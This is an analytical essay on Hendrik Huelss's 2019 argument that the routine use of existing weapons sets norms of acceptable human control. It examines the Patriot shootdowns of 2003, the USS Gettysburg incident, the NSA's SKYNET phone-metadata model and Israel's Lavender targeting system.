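# Hendrik Huelss's "Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force" (2019): how the use of existing weapons sets norms

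## The article, the debate it entered and its idea of procedural norms

Hendrik Huelss's *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force* (2019) is a short article in international relations about where standards for the use of military force come from. Huelss writes that the debate on new weapons mostly concerns the legal question of what treaties forbid and the ethical question of whether a machine should ever have the power to end a human life. He instead studies the routine operation of weapons that armed forces already own. People and technical systems share the work of detecting, identifying and attacking a target with these weapons, an arrangement he calls human-machine interaction. He claims that this interaction, outside any political or legal debate, sets its own standards for the acceptable use of force, which he calls procedural norms.

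Huelss was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Kent when the journal *Global Policy* published the article (volume 10, issue 3, pages 354–358). It is a conceptual essay that illustrates its idea with cases others had already reported. The two main cases are a US Patriot air defence battery that shot down a British jet in 2003 and SKYNET, a US programme that searched phone data for suspects. The article discusses air defence in a single paragraph.

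### What states were arguing about

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense adopted this wording in a 2012 directive. The 2023 replacement changed the definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted.

Autonomous weapons are not new under the American definition. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s, arguably qualifies, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In August 2017, the British Ministry of Defence adopted a much narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". It classed machines that follow preset rules in response to their sensors as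 automated. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss (2017) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that no system in operation met the British definition. A government using that definition could therefore promise never to build autonomous weapons while giving up very little.

States had been discussing these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans weapons which cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. They held informal expert meetings for three years, then agreed in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, whose first session was postponed twice for budgetary reasons. Eighty-four countries attended the April 2018 session, which was the fifth meeting on the subject according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). The campaign is a coalition that wants a ban, and by then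 28 states were also calling for one, according to Huelss.

Delegations still disagreed about what they were discussing. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), some thought a working definition essential, while others thought the talks could go on without one. When some held that existing weapons were not the subject, others replied that the systems under discussion already existed. Delegations proposed rival descriptions, including a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention and a weapon that keeps learning by itself after launch. They also discussed whether to include close-in weapons systems, which fire on incoming targets within clearly defined parameters.

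A broad definition would open weapons already in service to regulation, while a narrow one would limit the talks to machines that nobody had built. The delegations also disagreed widely on policy. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Others proposed a political declaration or further work on how to apply existing law, and some held that existing law needed no addition. The group could adopt its report only by consensus, and its formal recommendation in 2018 was to meet again the following year.

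The other term in dispute was meaningful human control, the standard of how much understanding and influence a person must have over a use of force. The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes gave the fullest short account of it from these years in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for delegates in April 2016. They start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without really understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control.

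Between those two points lies a wide space, and Roff and Moyes deliberately left it open for negotiation. They did list what strengthens control:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- human action at the right time, with a chance to intervene;
- accountability to some agreed standard.

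They treated how much of each is enough as a political question. The phrase "meaningful human control" has stayed in use. The International Committee of the Red Cross used it in the title of a November 2026 statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urging states to preserve such control.

In a paper that Huelss cites, Roff and Moyes list open questions, including how far current practice should shape expectations for the future, given that existing military systems already limit human control. Huelss in effect answers that practice shapes those expectations whether or not anyone thinks it should.

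Huelss's complaint that the debate neglected this is only partly fair. Human-machine interaction was a separate item on the expert group's 2018 agenda, and delegations examined the whole life of a weapon, from research to the assessment after use, to find the points at which people exert control. But they were asking what control states ought to require, while Huelss asks how much control the users of existing weapons have already come to accept.

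### Three kinds of norm

Huelss uses "norm" in a sense taken from international relations research, to mean a standard of appropriate action that a group shares. Treaty rules, moral convictions and unwritten professional customs can all be norms. He divides norms into three kinds, which differ in origin, function and how far they have been written down.

| Kind of norm | Where it comes from | What it does | How far it is written down |
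|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Formal negotiation and law-making | Mainly prohibits | Codified, though the text leaves room for interpretation |
| Ethical | Moral reflection and argument | Mainly prescribes the right thing to do | Less, except where it overlaps with law, as in basic human rights |
| Procedural | Established ways of operating in an organisation | Tells people how to do a job properly | Sometimes in manuals and training, more often not |

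Legal and ethical norms both come out of deliberation, the open argument and negotiation through which people consciously choose a standard. Huelss's examples are the rejection of chemical and of nuclear weapons, where the standard comes first and then shapes what states normally do in war. Procedural norms form in the opposite order, as people settle into a way of working and then draw their idea of what is appropriate from what is normal.

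Suppose, for example, that an accounts department's manual requires two people to check every invoice against the delivery note. When time runs short at the end of the month, the second person starts signing whatever the first has initialled. Nothing goes wrong, and new staff, who learn the job by watching their colleagues, do the same. After a year, the others see someone who insists on reading each invoice as slow rather than careful, and tell her so. Nobody decided to abolish the second check, and the manual still requires it. If the manager eventually rewrites the manual to match what people do, their routine becomes the official rule.

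Huelss thinks the same sequence applies to armed forces, including the last step, in which standards that grow out of military procedure can reshape legal and ethical norms. Technology matters here because the way people use a device shapes the procedure around it. He writes that the availability of a technology creates "conditions of possibility" for certain practices, which people then take up, so the technology does not dictate the outcome.

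Huelss's concept of procedural norms is broad. He allows that armed forces may write procedures into manuals and training, though he thinks procedures more often arise where guidelines are missing or where people depart from them. A drill that a general staff approved and a shortcut that a crew invented can therefore both give rise to a procedural norm, although the drill involved much more conscious choice.

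The other is the step from "normal" to "appropriate". Huelss defines a normal action statistically, as what most people do. But if most people in an office skip a check and feel guilty about it, the practice is common but no norm supports it. The norm exists once they treat skipping as the proper way to work, and in the example above the reprimand is the sign that they do. Huelss does not derive this step or offer general evidence for it. He calls it the "underlying theoretical assumption" of procedural norms: once people have established a practice, an understanding of what is appropriate follows. To support him, a case needs to show some sign of that understanding as well as the practice.

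### The thesis

Huelss argues that how people and machines interact matters more for the use of force than a weapon's degree of autonomy. A person may formally make every decision and still have little control if everything she knows about the target comes from a system. When armed forces routinely work this way, they set a practical standard for how much human control is enough. This standard competes with the one diplomats are trying to negotiate, and Huelss thinks it has the advantage because legal and ethical norms are vague and distant, while procedures specify the next step. Standards set through use may therefore displace political decisions. He expects machine learning to make this worse because when nobody can retrace how an algorithm reached its result, people lose the ability to doubt it, and norms governing force may be "increasingly created by machines".

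Huelss argues this more confidently in the conclusion than in the abstract. In the abstract, he warns that public deliberation is "at risk" of giving way to functional procedures. In the conclusion, he states as fact that the military setting already determines what counts as normal force and will continue to do so, a stronger claim that needs much more support.

Huelss supports his argument partly with the claim that people often already fail to exert meaningful control over fighter jets, drones and cruise missiles, because they depend on information from the system and have no outside basis for doubting it. Hardly anyone contests this. The lack of protest is as important to his argument as the lack of control, since it suggests that a standard of sufficient control has formed without anyone having proposed it. He makes the claim in passing and cites no study for it there, though he later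 turns to Merel Ekelhof's work on fighter jets.

### Control spread over many hands

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) set out to describe how Western armed forces choose and attack targets in practice. She was then a doctoral candidate at VU University Amsterdam, working on a commission from the Dutch defence and foreign ministries. She attended targeting courses and wargames, observed exercises, and spoke with more than fifty military practitioners.

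Her framework is the targeting cycle in NATO doctrine. Before it starts, the alliance's political council sets the objectives and approves broad sets of targets. Six phases follow:

1. The commander turns the political objectives into military tasks.
2. Staff develop individual targets, check the intelligence behind them, review them against the law and rank them.
3. Planners match a weapon or other means to each target and estimate the harm to civilians.
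4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
5. The units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess the effects, and their results feed back into the first phase.

Looking only at the weapon means looking only at the fifth phase of targeting, when other people have already made most of the choices that determine who or what it will hit. One intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence staff do some 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Software that sorts surveillance data for them may therefore influence the choice of targets at least as much as any autonomy in the weapon. Huelss follows Ekelhof in treating the use of force as a long process that includes data collection, which is why his article on weapons discusses a phone-data programme like SKYNET.

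In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post for the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Ekelhof worked through a single mission. An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain, with satellite-guided bombs. Staff have approved the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound, a computer suggests when to release them, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot will probably never see the compound in that weather, and does not gather intelligence or conduct a legal analysis during the attack.

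Whether this is meaningful human control can be argued either way. Pressing a switch on a computer's cue is close to what Roff and Moyes ruled out, but the pilot has been properly briefed and expects a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks this may be the wrong question. She would ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions, and she proposes to speak of "distributed control", spread over many people, and sometimes technologies, in different phases of the cycle.

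Huelss cites Ekelhof for the claim that human control in contemporary weapons systems is "deeply compromised and distributed". She does find that control is distributed, but "deeply compromised" goes further than she does. She holds that people exercise control throughout the targeting cycle, and that autonomous technology could lead to a loss of control but need not, and might even increase it by providing better information. The pilot in her example can release a bomb without seeing the target because analysts, legal advisers and a commander have already examined it, under a doctrine that NATO wrote and adopted. This involves a good deal of deliberation, even if it happens inside the military and out of public view.

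Ekelhof's study leaves out systems that armed forces use in self-defence, such as the Patriot, because a crew facing an incoming missile has no time for an elaborate targeting process. This matters for Huelss because her findings on how control is spread in planned attacks do not apply to air defence.

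## Acceptable human control: the Patriot missile case

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against ballistic missiles, and it can also shoot down aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. A radar scans the sky, a computer classifies each object the radar detects, and a small crew in a van follows the results on screens. The crew relies almost entirely on the system to know what is in the sky, which makes Patriot a natural test of Huelss's idea.

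Patriot can engage targets in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, but a person must authorise fire. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at whatever meets its criteria unless a person stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapons system under the American definition. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984, thirty years before diplomats began to discuss such weapons.

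*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains where Patriot's automatic mode came from. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s missile defence system designed to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would have mattered little. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are more likely and more serious. Its automatic mode is also close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement.

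### The loss of Tornado ZG710

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the first days of the Iraq war, the British Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing both crew members instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

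Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a friendly identification signal. One category was the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions and so threatens the battery itself. The criteria for this category were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those that Iraq might have. When the Tornado began its descent towards the base, its flight path met these criteria, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery.

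The battery then sent a friend-or-foe signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically with a code. The battery received no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could check only for an encrypted code, because nobody had loaded the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft also used.

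The crew had little outside help. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The ministry calls this isolation "autonomous" operation, which is unrelated to the autonomy of a weapon.

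The crew fired in self-defence, in line with its rules of engagement. Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The ministry gives them about one minute to decide, a figure Huelss repeats, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. Neither the ministry nor Hawley explains how the time was measured, and they may have counted from different points, such as when the object appeared and when the computer classified it. The crew might have had time to consult the neighbouring battery in a minute, but hardly in ten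 seconds.

Public accounts also differ on the operating mode. The ministry describes a crew that chose to launch, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, write that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. But Hawley traces the Army's accidents that year to its reliance on automatic mode. Huelss's argument holds in either mode, because he is interested in whether a person can doubt the machine. Hawley writes that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

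### From an accident to a norm

Huelss concludes that human control depended on the accuracy of information that the system had processed. He notes that the accident did not end the use of Patriot or lead to a general challenge to automation in weapons, and that the crew escaped blame because it had followed procedure. He infers that a procedural norm had emerged for what counts as acceptable human control.

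The ministry's summary supports this less well than Huelss's quotation from it suggests. He quotes the line about trusting the system but replaces the next sentence with an ellipsis. The omitted sentence is the finding that a delay would probably have led to reclassification. He also stops before the end of the paragraph, where the board concludes that the firing doctrine, the training and the rules of engagement all contributed to the accident. The board therefore found that the crew had obeyed rules that were themselves at fault, which can excuse the crew without making the procedure acceptable.

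The Army's decision to keep Patriot also doesn't prove much, because an army may keep such a weapon for its ability to stop missiles, whatever it thinks of the way crews control it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage. Demand for Patriot is still strong. Sprenger (2026) reported in *Germany, US to expand shared production of Patriot interceptors, strike missiles* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to expand shared production of Patriot interceptors.

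Hawley offers better evidence for a norm. In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre, worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation", asked Hawley's laboratory why Patriot units had shot down friendly aircraft. Hawley's team read the Army's inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They found a "cultural norm of unwarranted trust in automation", which training reinforced by rewarding crews for mastering routines rather than for thinking. Huelss's theory requires evidence that soldiers regarded relying on the system as the proper way to work as well as the usual one, and this finding provides it.

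Psychologists call such over-trust automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Patriot had apparently done well against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army then grew complacent, shortened training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews.

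Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by US units in 2003, two of which (18 percent) destroyed friendly aircraft. That is the share of launches that were mistakes, not the rate at which the system misidentified aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over thirty days, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very rare error would eventually have put a crew in the same position as the one that fired on the Tornado.

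The official instructions on automatic mode changed as Huelss's theory predicts. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use this mode. In 1991, operators switched to it against Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. Deliberate choices also played a part, since engineers had begun upgrading Patriot against ballistic missiles in 1988 and people had to write and approve the new guidance. But Huelss could have made a stronger case from this history than from the aftermath of one accident.

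In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more weight on how the Pentagon buys software. Patriot's contractor, Raytheon, worked through a fixed sequence of stages and did most testing with soldiers only when the design was nearly complete and major changes were no longer possible. Operators had to cope with whatever the software handled badly. Hawley largely agrees, and warns against blaming the crews too much. If they are right, engineers and procurement officials shaped the standard of control as much as the daily routine of soldiers and machines did.

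Not everyone in the armed forces trusted Patriot. Ding reports that it was well known to have trouble telling friend from foe, and that pilots feared flying near the batteries because the radars so often locked on to them. Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft. Hawley had warned system and training developers about automatic mode in 1992, but by his own account the warning had no effect.

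### The F/A-18 and its consequences

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an extra check before any engagement. They had units keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In early April, interference between radars produced a false track, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

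*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) says that people kept the final authority to fire in both shoot-downs. That may be formally true, but according to Hawley, the officer at headquarters exercised this authority without realising it.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for that officer because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Unlike the colleagues in the accounts department described earlier, who reproached someone for checking too much, the board wanted to punish someone for checking too little. This suggests that the Army did not officially regard trust in the system as enough. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. The two positions are compatible, because the standard that the Army was prepared to defend after a death differed from the one that soldiers had learned before it.

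The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get approval when a ballistic missile is incoming, so this in effect ended Patriot's role in the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested against one. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

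The Defense Science Board finished its own review in 2004. It criticised the poor performance of the friend-or-foe equipment, which training exercises had already exposed, and the weak links between air defence systems. It also found that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation was suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board called for software, displays and training that would give operators more control.

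### Revised, or only adjusted?

All this can be read as evidence that the armed forces contested and revised the standard. Commanders changed the launcher procedure within days, the Air Force took away the units' freedom to fire, and an official advisory board publicly rejected the operating philosophy behind the accidents. On this reading, the norm of trusting the system had formed before 2003 and the accidents discredited it, so Huelss has the order of events wrong.

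One could also see the case as only an adjustment by specialists. None of these reviews proposed giving up automatic fire. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control over an automated system, and Hawley supports a high degree of automation against large missile attacks. The Army's inquiry reports and the full Defense Science Board report are secret. The board's task force consisted of retired generals, consultants and people from defence companies and research organisations.

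The armed forces raised the amount of human control they expected over a Patriot launch, so Huelss understates how far they contested the old standard. He is right that they did so with very little public debate. His scheme has no obvious place for this kind of decision, because senior officers and advisers deliberately chose a stricter standard, as legislators might, but within the military and as a matter of procedure.

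Crews' daily practice after 2003 supports Huelss's argument better. Hawley observed a later test of upgraded Patriot software in which errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent". By 2017, the Army had added oversight to the decisions leading to a launch and accepted that the system could be wrong, and trainees learned to question its classifications. But training was not much longer, soldiers still left crew posts before mastering them, and similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

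For roughly twenty years, systems such as Patriot had already operated under a formal requirement of "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Hawley writes that the requirement had little effect, and that officials and developers considered it met by not much more than "a warm body at the system's control station". This is good evidence for Huelss's claim that working practice prevails over vague formal standards. It is also directly relevant to "meaningful human control", which diplomats have also not clearly defined.

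### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job at sea and has nearly identical operating modes, but Kahn and colleagues found that the two services used their systems differently. The Army tended to rely on the machine's decisions, while the Navy taught sailors that the equipment could fail and that they had to make the judgement themselves. The comparison supports Huelss's view that human-machine interaction matters more than a weapon's degree of autonomy. But the Navy's approach has also failed. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

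On 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had attacked the ships that night. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The Navy released its investigation, with heavy redactions, on 4 December 2025.

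Much of the equipment had been unreliable. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the friend-or-foe system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. The jets appeared on the cruiser's system as "unknown". In TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a Navy officer said that faulty Aegis software had also impaired friend-or-foe identification on other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis.

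The ships had also trained little together. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's crew had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes on the Houthis, and its watch team did not understand when or how the jets would return.

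The investigators nevertheless blamed the captain most, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but failed to step in, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

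This over-reliance differs from what Hawley found among Patriot crews, who had learned to assume the system was right. The Gettysburg's watch team wrongly believed its data link and friend-or-foe equipment were working, partly because nobody had properly reported the failures. Better reporting might have corrected that belief without any change in norms. The case also provides little evidence about automatic fire, since the captain himself decided to shoot.

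The inquiry into the lost jet reveals more about what the Navy regards as acceptable control. In 2003, the RAF board accepted that the Patriot crew had followed its rules and criticised the rules. The Navy's investigators judged the captain against "the totality of information" available to him, so a commander must look beyond the label on a screen. He lost his command in January 2025. This counts against the idea that reliance on the system had become an accepted standard, though such an inquiry may reveal little about what crews treat as normal on an ordinary night. A senior official told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," and the Navy did not disclose the penalties it imposed.

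## Normal behaviour as a standard: the SKYNET case

The Patriot crews learned what was normal from their training and from each other. In SKYNET, Huelss's other main case, a computer calculates what is normal from the behaviour of people outside the armed forces, and anyone who departs from it becomes a possible target. Huelss concludes that "a flexible benchmark rather than a fixed political norm" then defines the appropriate use of force.

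"Normal" can mean three things here. If most drivers on a road do 60 where the limit is 50, driving at 60 is normal in the statistical sense. If the accepted police practice is to stop only drivers who exceed 65, that practice is normal in the organisational sense. "Normal" can also mean right, and neither the drivers' usual speed nor the police practice settles whether it is right to drive past a school at 60.

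Huelss's step from the statistical sense to the organisational one matters little with Patriot, because the soldiers whose habits form the average also take their standard from it. With SKYNET, the average describes millions of Pakistani phone users, but it is American officials who need a standard for using force. Huelss connects the two with an idea from the French philosopher Michel Foucault.

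### Foucault's apparatus of security

Huelss sets out the idea in a longer companion article, *Norms are what machines make of them* (2019). In lectures in 1977 and 1978, Foucault contrasted two ways of governing people. In what he called discipline, authorities start with a model of correct behaviour, train people to match it, and class them as normal or abnormal by whether they do. In an "apparatus of security", authorities first measure how people behave and then take their standard from the distribution.

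In the road example, a posted speed limit is a form of discipline. Under an apparatus of security, the police would measure the traffic and stop the fastest one percent, whatever their speed. Drivers could not look up that limit, and it would rise whenever the traffic sped up. The political geographer Louise Amoore calls such a standard a "mobile norm". Foucault uses "apparatus" to mean the whole arrangement of people, devices and techniques, so Huelss can apply the term to a drone together with the analysts and databases behind it.

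Huelss goes too far in writing that in such a system "[a]ny deviation from the average will be counteracted". Police who stop the fastest one percent of drivers usually leave the slowest alone, because they already believe that speeding is dangerous. They can use measurements to identify unusual people, but they need some earlier judgement to decide which of those people matter.

### How SKYNET worked

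The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, developed SKYNET to find couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. Most public information about the method comes from June 2012 slides that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015).

The analysts started with metadata, which recorded calls and phone locations but not the content of the calls. They had records for about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan. For each phone they calculated 80 features describing how its user travelled and communicated. One was the number of different mobile network cells in which the phone had appeared, chosen because couriers travelled more than most people.

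The analysts then had seven couriers to use as examples. Their first model averaged the couriers' features and searched for phones close to that average. The second was a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and combines their answers into a score. To test the models, the analysts held back one courier at a time, trained on the other six, and checked whether the model could pick out the seventh from a random sample of Pakistani phones. They assumed that nobody in the sample was a courier.

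Seven examples are very few, so the analysts added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". They kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns, which put their own idea of suspicious travel into the training data.

The slides give false alarm rates for a threshold at which the model misses half the couriers. The last column below applies each rate to all 55 million phones.

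| Model | False alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the average courier, all features | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest, with phones from reports added | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Couriers are so rare that even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than couriers found. A rate of 0.1 percent would wrongly flag 55,000 people. If Pakistan had 100 couriers and the model found 50 of them, only about one in 1,100 flagged people would be a courier. At a rate of 0.008 percent, it would be one in 89. The 0.008 percent rate is also uncertain, since it amounts to eight phones in a test sample of 100,000.

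A method that finds one real courier in every 89 people it flags would still help an agency decide whose calls to follow, but it would be a terrible basis for deciding whom to kill. A courier is also more useful alive to an agency that hopes he will lead it to his superiors.

The analysts were using the scores to look for people to watch. Among the 500 highest-scoring phones, they found 21 that the agency already had under surveillance, when chance alone would have produced fewer than one. They took this as a sign that they were "on the right track", and called the results preliminary. A second presentation, also published by The Intercept, as *SKYNET* (2015), lists the courier models as one tool among many, including others that searched for people who often swapped SIM cards or only received calls. The presentation also shows a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the results,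 but it does not show how thorough this review was.

Huelss is only partly right to describe SKYNET as a search for anomalies in which nobody defines a legitimate target beforehand. The NSA used the courier model to search for people who resembled seven particular men, with ordinary Pakistanis as the contrast. This is supervised learning, in which people label the examples first. The NSA had therefore decided what it was looking for, but the model learned which combinations of travel and calls counted as courier-like. Huelss's term "flexible benchmark" fits those learned combinations well.

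### Ahmad Zaidan

Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received tapes of bin Laden's messages. The slide about Zaidan labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. He "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (2015) that he belonged to either.

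Huelss writes that SKYNET identified Zaidan as a possible member of both groups from his travel and phone calls. But the slide also gives him a number on a terrorism watch list, so, as The Intercept noted, the government had apparently identified him as a member before SKYNET flagged him. The model found only that his phone data resembled a courier's. That was probably true, since a reporter who travels to meet militants moves much as their couriers do, but the metadata could not show why he was travelling.

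Being flagged is also different from being a target. In 2017, Zaidan sued the US government together with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five aerial bombings in Syria. Both believed they were on the "Kill List". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* describes this as the colloquial name for a list of people the government considers proper subjects for killing or capture. Officials from several agencies decided whom to add, under a procedure President Obama set out in 2013.

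A federal district court in Washington dismissed Zaidan's claim in 2018 for lack of standing, meaning that he had not plausibly shown an injury for the court to consider. The judge accepted, for the purpose of the ruling, that SKYNET had listed him as a potential terrorist. But Zaidan had not pointed to anyone on that list whom the United States had attacked or targeted, and the judge regarded the link to the Kill List as speculation. The court did not decide whether Zaidan was on the Kill List.

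That ruling let Kareem's claim proceed, but the same court dismissed it in 2019 in *Kareem v. Haspel*, after the government invoked the state secrets privilege. *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing* (Klehm, 2021) reports that an appeals court also ruled against him in 2021, because he had no facts to establish that the missiles were American or aimed at him. Neither journalist's case therefore produced public evidence of how the government used SKYNET's scores.

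### Is a score a norm?

Signature strikes support Huelss's argument better than the SKYNET slides do. In these strikes, the attacker selects people by their pattern of behaviour without knowing who they are. Huelss quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA: "We kill people based on metadata." The pattern is the reason for the attack, whereas in the slides it is a reason to look more closely. But signature strikes do not necessarily fit Foucault's model of security. If officials decide in advance which patterns justify an attack, they set the standard first, as in discipline, though the public may never see it.

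One can object that a score is only evidence. Suppose a bank's computer flags a customer who usually shops locally and has suddenly bought three watches abroad. The unusual purchase is a reason to suspect fraud, which the bank prohibits, but buying watches doesn't itself break a rule. In the same way, officials could use a high SKYNET score to identify a possible courier, but not to decide whether they may kill couriers.

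However, evidence also needs a standard. Someone has to decide how high a score must be and what else an analyst must check before anyone acts on it. If analysts routinely act on every score above 90 and consider that doing their job properly, the cut-off has become a procedural norm for using the score.

Huelss would probably reply that the distinction between evidence and norm disappears once nobody can check the evidence. He writes that human control comes under pressure when the parameters for selecting targets are unclear, or when there is too much data arriving too fast for people to follow. In E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, he and Ingvild Bode extend his point about fighter jets to programmes like SKYNET, where an analyst may have a veto but little basis for using it, so that the benchmark determines the outcome in practice.

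This is a good reply, but it depends on how people use the scores. Huelss concedes in the companion article that picking out the "best" targets from movement patterns "does not automatically translate into a kill list". The SKYNET slides are not enough to settle the matter, but Israel's Lavender system, which came to light five years after Huelss wrote, provides a more direct test.

### Lavender

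In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’* that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to mark people in Gaza as suspects for assassination, with as many as 37,000 on its list at one point. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with known militants. The training data included some civil defence workers, which could lead a model to misclassify rescue work as militancy, much as Zaidan's reporting could be misclassified as a courier's work.

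Abraham's sources were unnamed intelligence officers, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the system had chosen someone. One source said that people acted as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. That check could catch a gross mistake but could not show whether the man was a militant.

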